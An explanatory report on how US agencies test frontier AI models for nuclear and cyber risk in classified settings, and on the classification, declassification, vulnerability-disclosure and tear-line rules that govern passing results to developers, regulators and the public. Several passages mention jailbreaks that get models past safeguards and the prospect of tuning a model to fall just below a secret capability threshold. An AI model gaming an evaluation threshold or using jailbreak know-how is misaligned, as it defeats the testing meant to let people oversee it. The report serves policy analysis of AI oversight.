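# Passing classified AI evaluation findings to uncleared regulators, developers and the public

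## What classified AI tests are and who may not read the results

A classified AI evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence model in which a government keeps the questions, the answers or the results secret. Governments run such tests on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, to find out whether they could help someone design a nuclear weapon or break into a computer network. In the United States, three bodies run most of these tests: the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity; and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

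Most of the people who have to act on the results of classified AI tests are not allowed to read them. These people include the engineers who built the model, civilian and foreign regulators, most legislative staff, and the public. Officials therefore have to choose how much of a finding to pass on and in what form. If they remove too much detail, the finding may be useless to the person who receives it.

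### The secrecy rules

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret. The United States uses three levels, which Executive Order 13526 defined in 2009 by the harm a leak could do. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The United Kingdom also has three levels (Official, Secret and Top Secret), and the European Union has four.

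A clearance is a government's formal finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Companies need a separate clearance for the premises where they keep such material. Even a person with the right clearance may read classified information only if whoever controls it judges that the person's official work requires it, a condition called need to know. An engineer at one AI company could hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to see how a rival's model scored. A British or EU clearance does not give access to American files unless an American agency has approved their release to the UK or the EU. Anyone without a clearance for a piece of information is uncleared.

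Nuclear weapons information follows a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or on the production of the nuclear material in them, is Restricted Data unless officials have released it. The data is secret from the moment it exists, even if nobody has marked it and no matter who produces it. On a plain reading of the statute, that includes data produced by a chatbot on a commercial server.

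Controlled unclassified information is less restricted than classified information. It covers material that a law or government-wide policy bars agencies from sharing freely, such as a company's trade secrets or details of an unrepaired software flaw. Recipients need an approved purpose but not a clearance, so the category is well suited to information that the government wants to share with a developer but not publish.

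### How the testing arrangement grew

The division of labour among the agencies dates from President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (24 October 2024), which split the testing of frontier models into an unclassified and a classified side. The AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor at the Commerce Department, was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models acting on their own. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department.

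Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a model could speed up hacking. NNSA had the same time to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. It also had to develop automated question sets, an interface for human red-teaming (attacking or trying to misuse a system as an adversary would), and the legal and technical means to move a company's private model into a secure building. The first nuclear evaluations were due within 30 days of NNSA receiving a model, and had to cover the model both as supplied and after modifications that might bring out more ability. NNSA was already testing Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The plans for biology and chemistry were more limited, consisting of a roadmap for future classified tests and a pilot project at the Energy Department. The roadmap had to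 include safeguards against outsiders mistaking the tests for weapons development.

The memorandum also required agencies to share their test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the protections for classified and controlled information. The institute, a civilian body that led only unclassified tests, was the main channel for telling developers when an agency concluded that their model could significantly harm public safety, and for passing on any advice on reducing the risk.

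In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up an interagency group to make this work, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The institute became CAISI in June 2025, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part in the taskforce.

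Testers get access to the models through agreements with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards (measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help), so testers can measure the model's knowledge as well as what it outputs with safeguards in place. The 2026 agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government give feedback through TRAINS. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims,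 but its announcement contains no rule for sending classified results back to the companies.

### What is left of the 2024 memorandum

The Biden memorandum no longer binds agencies. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Its section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", with no exception for the testing provisions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

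Several parts of the arrangement have a different basis, though. The Commerce Secretary made CAISI the industry's main contact, and CAISI's agreements are with the companies themselves. Statute requires NNSA to protect Restricted Data. The memorandum that TRAINS was set up to carry out is no longer in effect, but nothing in the new text dissolves TRAINS.

The earlier duties to share findings are gone. NSPM-11 has no public equivalent of the 30-day deadline for sharing results with Commerce, the single channel to developers, or the annual summaries of nuclear tests for the President. It did give the NSA, working with the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, 120 days to submit standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels", for publication "where appropriate". Security agencies are also to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint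 red-teaming, shared threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so secret instructions on nuclear testing may exist.

The memorandum is not addressed to Commerce. In June 2026 Horizon, a fellowship programme that places technical experts in federal offices, published an overview called *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* It described CAISI's future as uncertain and named the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) as possible sites for classified work. According to reports that same month, CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings.

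### Executive Order 14409

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed the order that now governs secret cyber testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things. They had to consult Commerce, through NIST, but Commerce has no lead role.

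One of the two is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the cyber abilities of AI models and sets the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The order contains no public definition beyond that, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to legislators. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting White House and other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, labelling a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both and objects that the agency that writes the standard also applies it, with nobody outside in a position to catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers'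 money.

The other is a voluntary framework for access. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who get the model before the public does so that they can strengthen their defences. The developer may help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

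Developers can decline to join the program but cannot decline its label, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. His complaint is strongest for models already on the market, which the NSA can test without anyone's permission. The agency still depends on developers to hand over unreleased models. A model kept for internal use may never enter the 30-day window, because the window is tied to a planned release. The America First Policy Institute has proposed closing that gap by making any system at or above the benchmark's level subject to disclosure, whatever its stage of development.

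Section 3(a) requires the agencies to build the benchmark while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The clause sets no deadline and does not define what is appropriate. It does not mention regulators, Congress or the public, or specify whether a developer gets a full report, a score or only the label. In a letter of 30 June 2026 to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) treated sharing as the NSA director's decision. Sharing with developers is now at an intelligence agency's discretion, whereas under the Biden memorandum the AI Safety Institute had to give them feedback, before deployment, on the risks that its own tests found.

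Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, but this does not take away powers officials hold under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

Outsiders can see little of how the scheme works in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not name the companies taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The White House has left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.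 In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which the article does not name. If the report is right, secret findings already decide which products reach the market, even though the order behind the scheme disclaims any licensing power.

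### The parts of a test result

A test result has several parts, and each can be secret for its own reason. Officials can sometimes release one part and withhold the rest.

A set of test questions about weapon design gives a hint to anyone trying to build a weapon, because it shows which steps the designers consider hard. Also, if the questions leak into a model's training data, later scores mean little.

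The model's outputs can be more sensitive still. A correct answer about weapon design may be Restricted Data even though a commercial product wrote it. The evaluators' marks on the answers are sensitive too. If a model offers ten solutions to a design problem, the list alone might be of little use to a reader who can't tell which to trust. If a cleared physicist has marked the fourth as correct, the reader no longer needs the expertise to pick it out.

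A single overall score reveals much less than scores broken down by topic, from which an adversary can learn which model to steal and what to use it for. An engineer would want the same breakdown to know where to look.

The threshold is sensitive because it indicates how much hacking ability the NSA thinks the country's networks can withstand, and because a developer who knew it could tune a model to fall just below it. But keeping it secret prevents outsiders from checking that the NSA treats companies alike. A developer could still estimate the threshold by submitting five models, learning which ones were covered, and comparing the answers with its own cyber tests.

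A test's method includes the techniques testers used to draw out a model's full ability, and sometimes intelligence about how foreign weapons programmes or hackers operate. The Biden memorandum allowed nuclear tests to use "relevant classified threat information". Describing such a test in too much detail could expose the source of that information.

The last category is weaknesses found during the test. Some are in the model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets a model past them. Others are flaws that the model discovered in other people's software. Unlike a bomb design, both are dangerous mainly until someone repairs them, so the case for secrecy weakens after the repair. Executive Order 14409 provides a way to disclose the software flaws, through a Treasury clearinghouse that coordinates repairs with industry. Jailbreaks have no such route, and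 their disclosure depends on the words "as appropriate".

In 2026, officials and companies separated these pieces, telling the public that some encryption had weaknesses and what to do about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, VandeHei reports. The administration asked them to pause, partly for fear that China would steal the work, and the matter stayed secret for months. In December, after the NSA had issued a public warning and guidance on upgrading, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Because the developers had made the discovery themselves, nobody had to explain it to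 them.

### Four groups of recipients

The uncleared recipients have different decisions to make, and no single summary would serve them all.

| Recipient | Decision | Parts of the result that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the developer | What to change in the model or its safeguards, and whether to delay release | Weaknesses found, examples of outputs, scores by topic |
| Civilian and foreign regulators | Whether the developer has met its legal duties, and whether to step in | Score, threshold, and enough of the method to judge reliability |
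| Legislators and their staff | Whether to change the law or the budget, and whether the testing agencies do their job | Patterns across many models, and the method in outline |
| The public, including outside researchers and firms that use the models | Whether to trust or use a model, and what to protect | The overall finding and practical advice |

The engineers need the most dangerous material, because they cannot fix a jailbreak without knowing roughly what it is. A regulator needs to know whether a bad score came from a sound test, but does not need the jailbreak itself. The EU's AI Office, for instance, enforces rules on the most capable models whether or not an American agency shares its findings. Congress could keep testing voluntary or require it for some models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service, but legislators would have to decide with little public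 evidence of what the voluntary tests have caught. The last group includes the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that Executive Order 14409 singles out for help. They need timely warning that attackers may soon have a better tool, and they need to know which of their systems to repair first, but they have no use for a model's score.

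## How officials decide what can be declassified

Most American secrets fall under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Biden White House began a review of the classification system in 2022. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, reported in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that the review had led to no new policies. In August 2026 the office's director still described Order 13526 as the governing text in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), and the office announced no replacement in its notices up to early November.

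### What officials may make secret

An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, the power to make something secret for the first time. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

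Cyber tests of AI models easily fit the listed subjects, which include "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security. Ownership limits classification more than subject does. The results of the NSA's own benchmark belong to the government, but the results of tests a developer runs on its own model at its own expense ordinarily do not. The NSA could not classify a company's published score just because the agency had measured something similar.

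If officials have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. They may not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. An agency could not lawfully classify a bad result to protect a developer's share price, or to hide that its own test was badly designed. But it could classify a result that embarrasses a company if the result would also help a hacker. The official who classifies a document must write a short reason on it, which only cleared people can read.

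People who lawfully hold classified information can challenge its classification and appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments. Holders outside the agency that classified the information have the same right, so a cleared engineer at an AI company could use it. In fiscal year 2024, the panel decided one such appeal, from someone at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark the information in smaller pieces.

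### Guides, paragraphs and combinations

In fiscal year 2024, 1,661 officials held original classification authority. Most people who write secret documents lack this authority and practise derivative classification, which means applying a decision someone else has already made. An evaluator who summarises a secret test report must carry its markings over to the summary. For other material, the evaluator consults a classification guide, which lists which facts about a programme are secret, at what level and for how long.

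The most important decision for a developer may be made before its model arrives, when officials write the benchmark's classification guide. If the guide lists overall scores as Secret, an analyst cannot send a score to an uncleared engineer, however useful it would be. Scores listed as unclassified don't need to be declassified.

The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found all but one deficient. Two did not give a classification level for each item, and three lacked specific reasons or left too much to the user's judgment. The sample included no guides from the NSA or the Energy Department. Inspectors also found errors in 34% of 161 classified documents. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which has little bearing on whether the contents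 should have been classified.

Authors must mark which portions of a document are classified, usually paragraph by paragraph. Where practical, they must put small amounts of classified material in a separate addendum or write a version of the document at the lowest possible classification level, as with tear-line summaries.

A report can still be unsafe to release after its secret paragraphs are removed. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of harmless facts if the combination reveals something new whose release would cause damage. Suppose an agency sends each of six developers its own model's overall score. One letter might reveal little to an outsider, but a foreign intelligence service could use a table of all six scores to decide which company to steal from first. The compilation rule is therefore a good reason to withhold the table, but not the individual letters.

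### Ways to release a secret

The official who classified the information can declassify it, as can a successor, a supervisor or someone with delegated authority. They must do so as soon as the information no longer meets the standards for classification. Each classification decision needs an end date or a triggering event. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Ten years is a long time for a test result, because developers replace frontier models within months, so an event would fit better. For instance, an official could set a score to be declassified once a freely downloadable model matches it.

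In exceptional cases, an agency may release information that still qualifies for secrecy if its head, or the senior official in charge of classification, decides that the public interest outweighs the likely damage. The rule allowing this leaves the decision to that official's discretion and gives outsiders no right to challenge it in court.

Agencies may still withhold declassified information on other legal grounds, such as protecting trade secrets. They also do not publish everything that was never classified. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that the voluntary framework for covered frontier models was unclassified, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official said the framework's unclassified status did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

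Politicians can override the agencies. The Director of National Intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the agency it came from. In July 2026 Trump said the acting director could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A former official warned that careless use of the power could expose hacking tools and get people killed. The House intelligence committee also has a procedure for releasing secrets in the public interest, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. The President has five days to object, after which the committee can refer the matter to the full House. Congress can also order a review by statute. These routes all depend on a politician taking an interest in a particular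 secret, so they are unlikely to help an engineer waiting for a test result.

Outsiders can ask for a mandatory declassification review or, through a separate process, file a freedom of information request. For a mandatory review, the requester must describe a document well enough for the agency to find it. The agency must then release whatever no longer qualifies for secrecy, unless another law allows it to withhold it. For secret AI tests, the first obstacle is knowing what to ask for, because an agency may refuse to confirm that a document exists if its existence is classified.

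Intelligence agencies, including the NSA, also do not have to accept review requests from anyone other than American citizens and permanent residents. The NSA could therefore refuse a request for a score from the EU's AI Office or from Anthropic as a company, although one of Anthropic's American employees could submit one.

### How long reviews take

The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) sets out the current deadlines for outside requests. These deadlines are far longer than the 30-day access window for covered models.

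| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Government access to a covered model before other partners | Up to 30 days |
| Agency decision on information that a contractor thinks should be secret | 30 days |
| Agency's first decision on a mandatory review request | 1 year |
| Agency's decision on an internal appeal | 180 days |
| Notice to the agency of a panel appeal, and the agency's reply | Up to 90 days |
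| New deadline if the panel returns an overdue case to the agency | A further year or 180 days, plus 30 days |

If an agency uses all the time allowed and refuses the request at both stages, the requester waits about a year and a half to reach the appeals panel, 18 times as long as the access window.

The wait at the panel is much longer. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 appeals over mandatory reviews, closed another 44 that were ineligible or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. That reduced the backlog by 24, to about 1,200, and at that rate it would take about 50 years to clear. Two of the appeals it decided had case numbers from 2014 and 2015. Agencies across the government had the equivalent of 97 full-time employees working on mandatory reviews.

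According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the panel still had more than 1,200 cases in August 2026, over half of them there because an agency had missed a deadline. Under the new procedures, the panel can send such cases back for faster handling and look for rulings that would settle several appeals at once. Its rulings bind the whole government, and only the President can overturn them, so one ruling on AI test scores could force several agencies to rewrite their guides.

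When the panel does reach a case, it often finds that the agency withheld too much. Of the 33 documents it reviewed in fiscal year 2024, it released 20 in full and six in part. But these documents included records about Laos in 1961 and Iraq in 1991, so the figures are a poor guide to how the panel would treat findings from a recent cyber test.

Despite the backlog, an agency can act on its own, and the NSA could declassify one of its results in an afternoon if the right official agreed. But agencies can also keep information secret for decades without being forced to release it. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress, complained in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that a 7,000-word summary of intelligence from before the September 11 attacks was still secret. Some agencies are testing AI tools to speed up declassification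 reviews. For a 30-day test of a model, it would be more useful to decide before the model arrives what the developer may see, and to write that into the classification guide.

### Why nuclear findings are harder to release

Restricted Data, the category for nuclear weapons information, follows different rules. The Energy Department sets them out in 10 CFR 1045, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules.

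Under Order 13526, information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, but under the nuclear rules, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed secret until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides otherwise. The regulation also prohibits automatic declassification of Restricted Data, so its secrecy has no expiry date.

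Only the director of the Energy Department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security can declassify Restricted Data, and the director must first find that publication would not pose an "undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, the Defense Department must also agree. The director's office is separate from NNSA, the part of the department that runs the nuclear tests of AI models. The director also makes the final decision on appeals, so the interagency panel cannot overturn a refusal.

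The regulation distinguishes between declassifying information and declassifying a document. To release a secret fact about weapon design, the department has to decide that the fact no longer needs protection. To release a test report, a trained reviewer can follow existing guides and confirm that the remaining text neither contains nor reveals the fact. An evaluator could therefore get approval to write that a model gave dangerous help without anyone declassifying the help, though the developer might not be able to do much with that sentence.

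Other agencies and members of the public may propose that the department declassify nuclear information. But people with access to nuclear secrets must follow a "no comment" policy when those secrets appear in public. A cleared physicist who finds a model's answer posted online cannot tell the developer whether it is correct, because the confirmation would help a weapon designer.

### When a model writes the secret

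If an employee of a weapons laboratory asks a model a secret question about weapon design during a government test and gets an accurate answer, the laboratory's trained reviewers can handle that answer under the ordinary nuclear rules, and the developer's engineers may never see it.

The legal position is less clear if the developer's own staff get the same answer in their office. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may decide whether information that people in the United States generate privately, without a government contract, is Restricted Data. They must decide in writing and cannot delegate this. The regulation counts companies as "persons", so the rule would probably cover a commercial model's output. It is harder to say whether the rule would still apply if the developer had an unrelated government contract.

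The transcript may be classified even before the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides, and the company's uncleared engineers cannot reliably tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. They can delete the transcript, but the model may write the same answer again.

Whether the model itself is classified is a harder question. The regulation defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information". Read literally, this might cover the file of a model that reliably produces a secret design, even if the model is a commercial product running on thousands of servers. The case for classifying the model is weakest when it only repeats textbook physics, because the Energy Department makes an exception for information in previously declassified subjects that is already widely available in the open literature. But a model could also combine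 public facts into something secret, because the nuclear rules, like Order 13526, provide for classification by compilation.

Cyber findings do not raise this problem in the same way. If a company's model writes a new hacking tool during the company's own tests, the tool may be dangerous, but Order 13526 does not make it secret unless the government owns or controls it or had it produced.

### Software flaws found during tests

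When the government tests a model that is good at hacking, the model will find flaws in other companies' software. The government must then decide whether to tell the vendor, who can repair the flaw, or keep it secret for use in spying or military operations. It makes this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a board of representatives from security and civilian departments. The NSA provides the secretariat. Other agencies have five business days to respond to the proposed decision and then try to settle any disagreement before the board votes. Board members consider how widely people use the affected product, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, how much damage the flaw could do, and how useful it is for intelligence. If they choose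 disclosure, the vendor should hear within seven business days where possible. If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider it every year.

Unlike mandatory declassification review, this process could produce an answer within a 30-day test, but the published figures do not show how often the answer is yes. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own internal review. The rest included some that vendors had fixed before the agency told them. The first official annual count, for 2023, listed 39 disclosures, ten of them for flaws that had entered the process in earlier years. It did not include the number kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate a disclosure rate.

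A flaw that a model finds during an NSA test would appear to qualify for the process. But the charter recognises limits set by nondisclosure agreements with private companies, and Executive Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure requirements when developers hand over covered models. These requirements are presumably meant to protect the developer's secrets, but if the parties draft them too broadly, they could also delay a warning to the company whose software has the flaw. The number of flaws may be a bigger difficulty, because a board that disclosed 39 in a year would need a much faster procedure if a single model found hundreds.

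Once the government has decided to disclose a flaw, its new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, can help get it repaired. The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to combine reports from government and industry, rank the most serious flaws and coordinate repairs. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it cannot order companies to fix anything, and the administration had not said which agency would run its daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. Those details matter because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for attackers.

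Software flaws are among the easiest findings to pass on, because a vendor can repair a faulty line of code without knowing which model found it, what score the model received or that a secret test took place. Executive Order 14409 tells the government's AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse to discover and check flaws as well as coordinate patches, but it does not require the NSA to hand over every flaw from its classified tests. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, although the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to repair first.

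### The case for keeping scores and thresholds secret

The Next Web's account of the classified cyber benchmarks and threshold includes no official explanation for the secrecy, but there is a serious argument that releasing scores would show adversaries what works. A foreign intelligence service deciding which model to steal may discount a company's claims as advertising, but it would have good reason to trust an NSA result, especially from a test with the safeguards removed. The threshold would also give some indication of how strong the country's defences are, and none of this information could be taken back once released.

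The case for hiding an overall cyber score is strongest before a model is released and loses much of its force once the model goes on sale. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so a high score would direct spies to a particular company's servers. After release, anyone with an account can run their own tests, though they may not be able to measure what the model does without safeguards. Governments have also published such results before, as when the American and British AI safety institutes jointly released a named Anthropic model's results on cyber tasks in November 2024.

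Nuclear results are different, because a correct bomb design remains useful for decades. Even scores broken down by topic could show a weapons programme which parts of a model's advice to trust.

Publishing the threshold alone would reveal little, because a number on a secret scale doesn't mean much without the test questions. Publishing which models are covered would reveal more, but would only roughly locate the threshold. If the label depends on a single ranking of ability, the labels of ten models can place the threshold in one of eleven positions: below them all, above them all, or in one of the nine gaps between them. An adversary who had tested the models on either side of the gap would learn roughly how capable a model must be to be covered. The label is hard to hide anyway, because the government and developers plan to give covered models to trusted partners before the public gets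 them.

None of this is a strong reason to keep a developer from seeing its own results. The developer already has the model, so the main risks are that the developer leaks the findings or trains its next model to score just below the threshold. Officials could reduce the second risk by sharing the weaknesses they found but withholding the questions and the exact threshold.

Order 13526 has no procedure for declassifying a result for only one company. Officials can instead clear some of the company's staff, or leave suitable findings unclassified and share them as controlled unclassified information. The Information Security Oversight Office found that only half of federal agencies had completed their policies for that category by the end of fiscal year 2024. Commerce, Energy and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had done so. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence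 did not expect to finish until the end of 2029.

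## How a tear-line summary is written

When officials decide that part of a secret finding can go to people without clearances, American intelligence agencies often write it up with a tear line. The name comes from paper reports, in which the secret text was above a line and the reader could tear off the version below it and pass it on.

The rules are in two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. One is *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Directive 209, 2012). The other, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (Directive 208, 2017), has broader rules on making intelligence reports useful to more readers. Both bind only intelligence agencies, which include the NSA but not CAISI. Only the intelligence office of the Energy Department counts as one, so the directives probably do not cover NNSA's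 tests of AI models for nuclear risks.

A tear line can itself be classified. Under Directive 209, it should have looser limits on who may read the information and, "when possible", a lower classification. A Top Secret report can therefore have a Secret tear line, which is useful to an official at another agency but not to an engineer without a clearance.

### When an agency has to write one

Agencies must generally issue a tear line with any intelligence report that contains threat information. The requirement is most explicit for threat reports marked "originator controlled", which readers may not pass on without permission from the agency that wrote them. Even among these there are exceptions, including the President's daily brief and National Intelligence Estimates, which are the agencies' joint assessments of major questions. The tear line must be unclassified if an agency circulates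 an unevaluated report that describes a threat to a particular American target or identifies a method of attack.

It is unclear whether AI test results count as "threat information", because Directive 209 does not define the term. A report that criminals plan to attack a hospital plainly qualifies, but a report that a commercial model completed some hacking tasks in a laboratory describes what an attacker could do when there is no attacker yet. The NSA could reasonably decide either way. If it decided that benchmark results were not threat information, it might write a tear line only when someone asked.

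Each agency has a named contact for tear-line requests, and the requester has to state who will read the summary and why. The agency should normally respond within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the country's infrastructure. Seven days is well within the 30 days that the government may have with a covered frontier model. The agency can refuse a request if it gives a reason. The requester can then appeal to the head of the agency that wrote the report, and agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the Director of National Intelligence.

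Directive 209 gives an uncleared developer no way to make a request itself, because the directive provides for requests from intelligence agencies and from recipients of the original report. An agency that had the report would need to ask on the developer's behalf, and the developer might not know that the report exists.

### What the writer keeps and removes

The agency that produced the classified report writes and approves the tear line. The requester may propose wording, which the agency must try to accommodate, but the agency has the final say. For terrorism warnings that involve several agencies, the National Counterterrorism Center can call a meeting to settle the text. AI tests have no similar arrangement, although a single test could involve classified information from both the NSA and the Energy Department.

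The writer keeps the substance of the report and removes anything that would identify a sensitive source or method. Directive 209 also allows the writer to omit other information, such as details of covert action and material that a foreign government supplied on condition that it not be shared further.

Suppose a secret report reads: "An informant in the group's private chat channel says it will attack Ohio hospitals next week through an old flaw in their remote-login software." The tear line might read: "Criminals may attack Ohio hospitals next week through an old flaw in their remote-login software. The source is potentially credible." This version omits the informant and the chat channel but keeps the target, timing and method of attack. Directive 209 prescribes two labels for raw threat reports, "potentially credible" and "undetermined", the second for when the agency does not know enough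 to judge the source.

The hospitals can update their software without knowing about the informant, so the summary leaves out almost nothing they need. AI test results are harder to summarise this way because a score means little to a reader who doesn't know what the testers asked the model to do or how much help they gave it.

Under Directive 209, the facts and judgments in a tear line must be consistent with the original report. Directive 208 also requires confidence levels and wording about probability to match. A judgment that is "likely" in the secret version cannot become "certain" in the public one. The directive also calls for context and some indication of how good the underlying sources are. A related directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, explains that readers need this information to judge the analysis for themselves.

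If an agency changes its assessment of a source's credibility after sending out a tear line, it must also tell recipients promptly. For an AI test, the equivalent would be sending a correction if the testers found that their scoring program had miscounted.

Directive 208 ranks its principles by importance, and the first is to know the customer. Analysts should decide before publication whether they are writing for a particular reader or a general audience. The directive encourages agencies to share analysis with companies where law and policy allow. It favours NATO partners and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, among foreign readers. This preference helps UK AISI more than the EU's AI Office, though a separate disclosure policy governs any release to foreigners.

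### How well the practice works

Official evidence on tear lines is scarce. The closest thing to a count comes from a report by the Program Manager for the Information Sharing Environment, a federal official who monitored how agencies shared terrorism intelligence. The *2010 Report on the Interagency Threat Assessment and Coordination Group* describes a small team of police officers, firefighters, health officials and federal analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center. They read secret reports every day and asked for lower classifications on the ones their colleagues around the country could use.

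Between October 2009 and September 2010, the team made 74 such requests. Agencies granted 58, refused ten to protect sources, and had yet to decide six. The success rate is high, but the team may have avoided requesting reports it was unlikely to get. The figures also cover lowered classifications, not tear lines, and they predate Directive 209.

The vast majority of readers surveyed about the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence products rated them "very important" or "critical" to their work. The directors of regional intelligence centres also reported improvements but still wanted the information sooner.

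More recent evidence comes from the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024. It deals with cyber threat information, such as signs that a particular attacker has entered a network, and does not assess tear lines. The inspectors found that agencies generally shared this information on time, but several departments complained about its quality:

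- The Treasury said that information from other agencies was typically classified, which made it much less useful. When agencies did declassify it, they often sent it without any context.
- Commerce said that many of the entries it received through an unclassified government feed lacked the information needed to tell whether they were still relevant.
- The Defense Department said that other agencies sometimes took weeks to provide enough information to act on.

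The Treasury's complaint is the most relevant to AI tests, because it shows that a finding can be declassified and still be of little use to the recipient. One Treasury office tries to avoid this by rewriting threat intelligence for banks after the department's intelligence staff have verified it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency stopped sharing classified threat indicators in 2024 and moved to an unclassified service, having concluded that the results did not justify the technology and staff costs.

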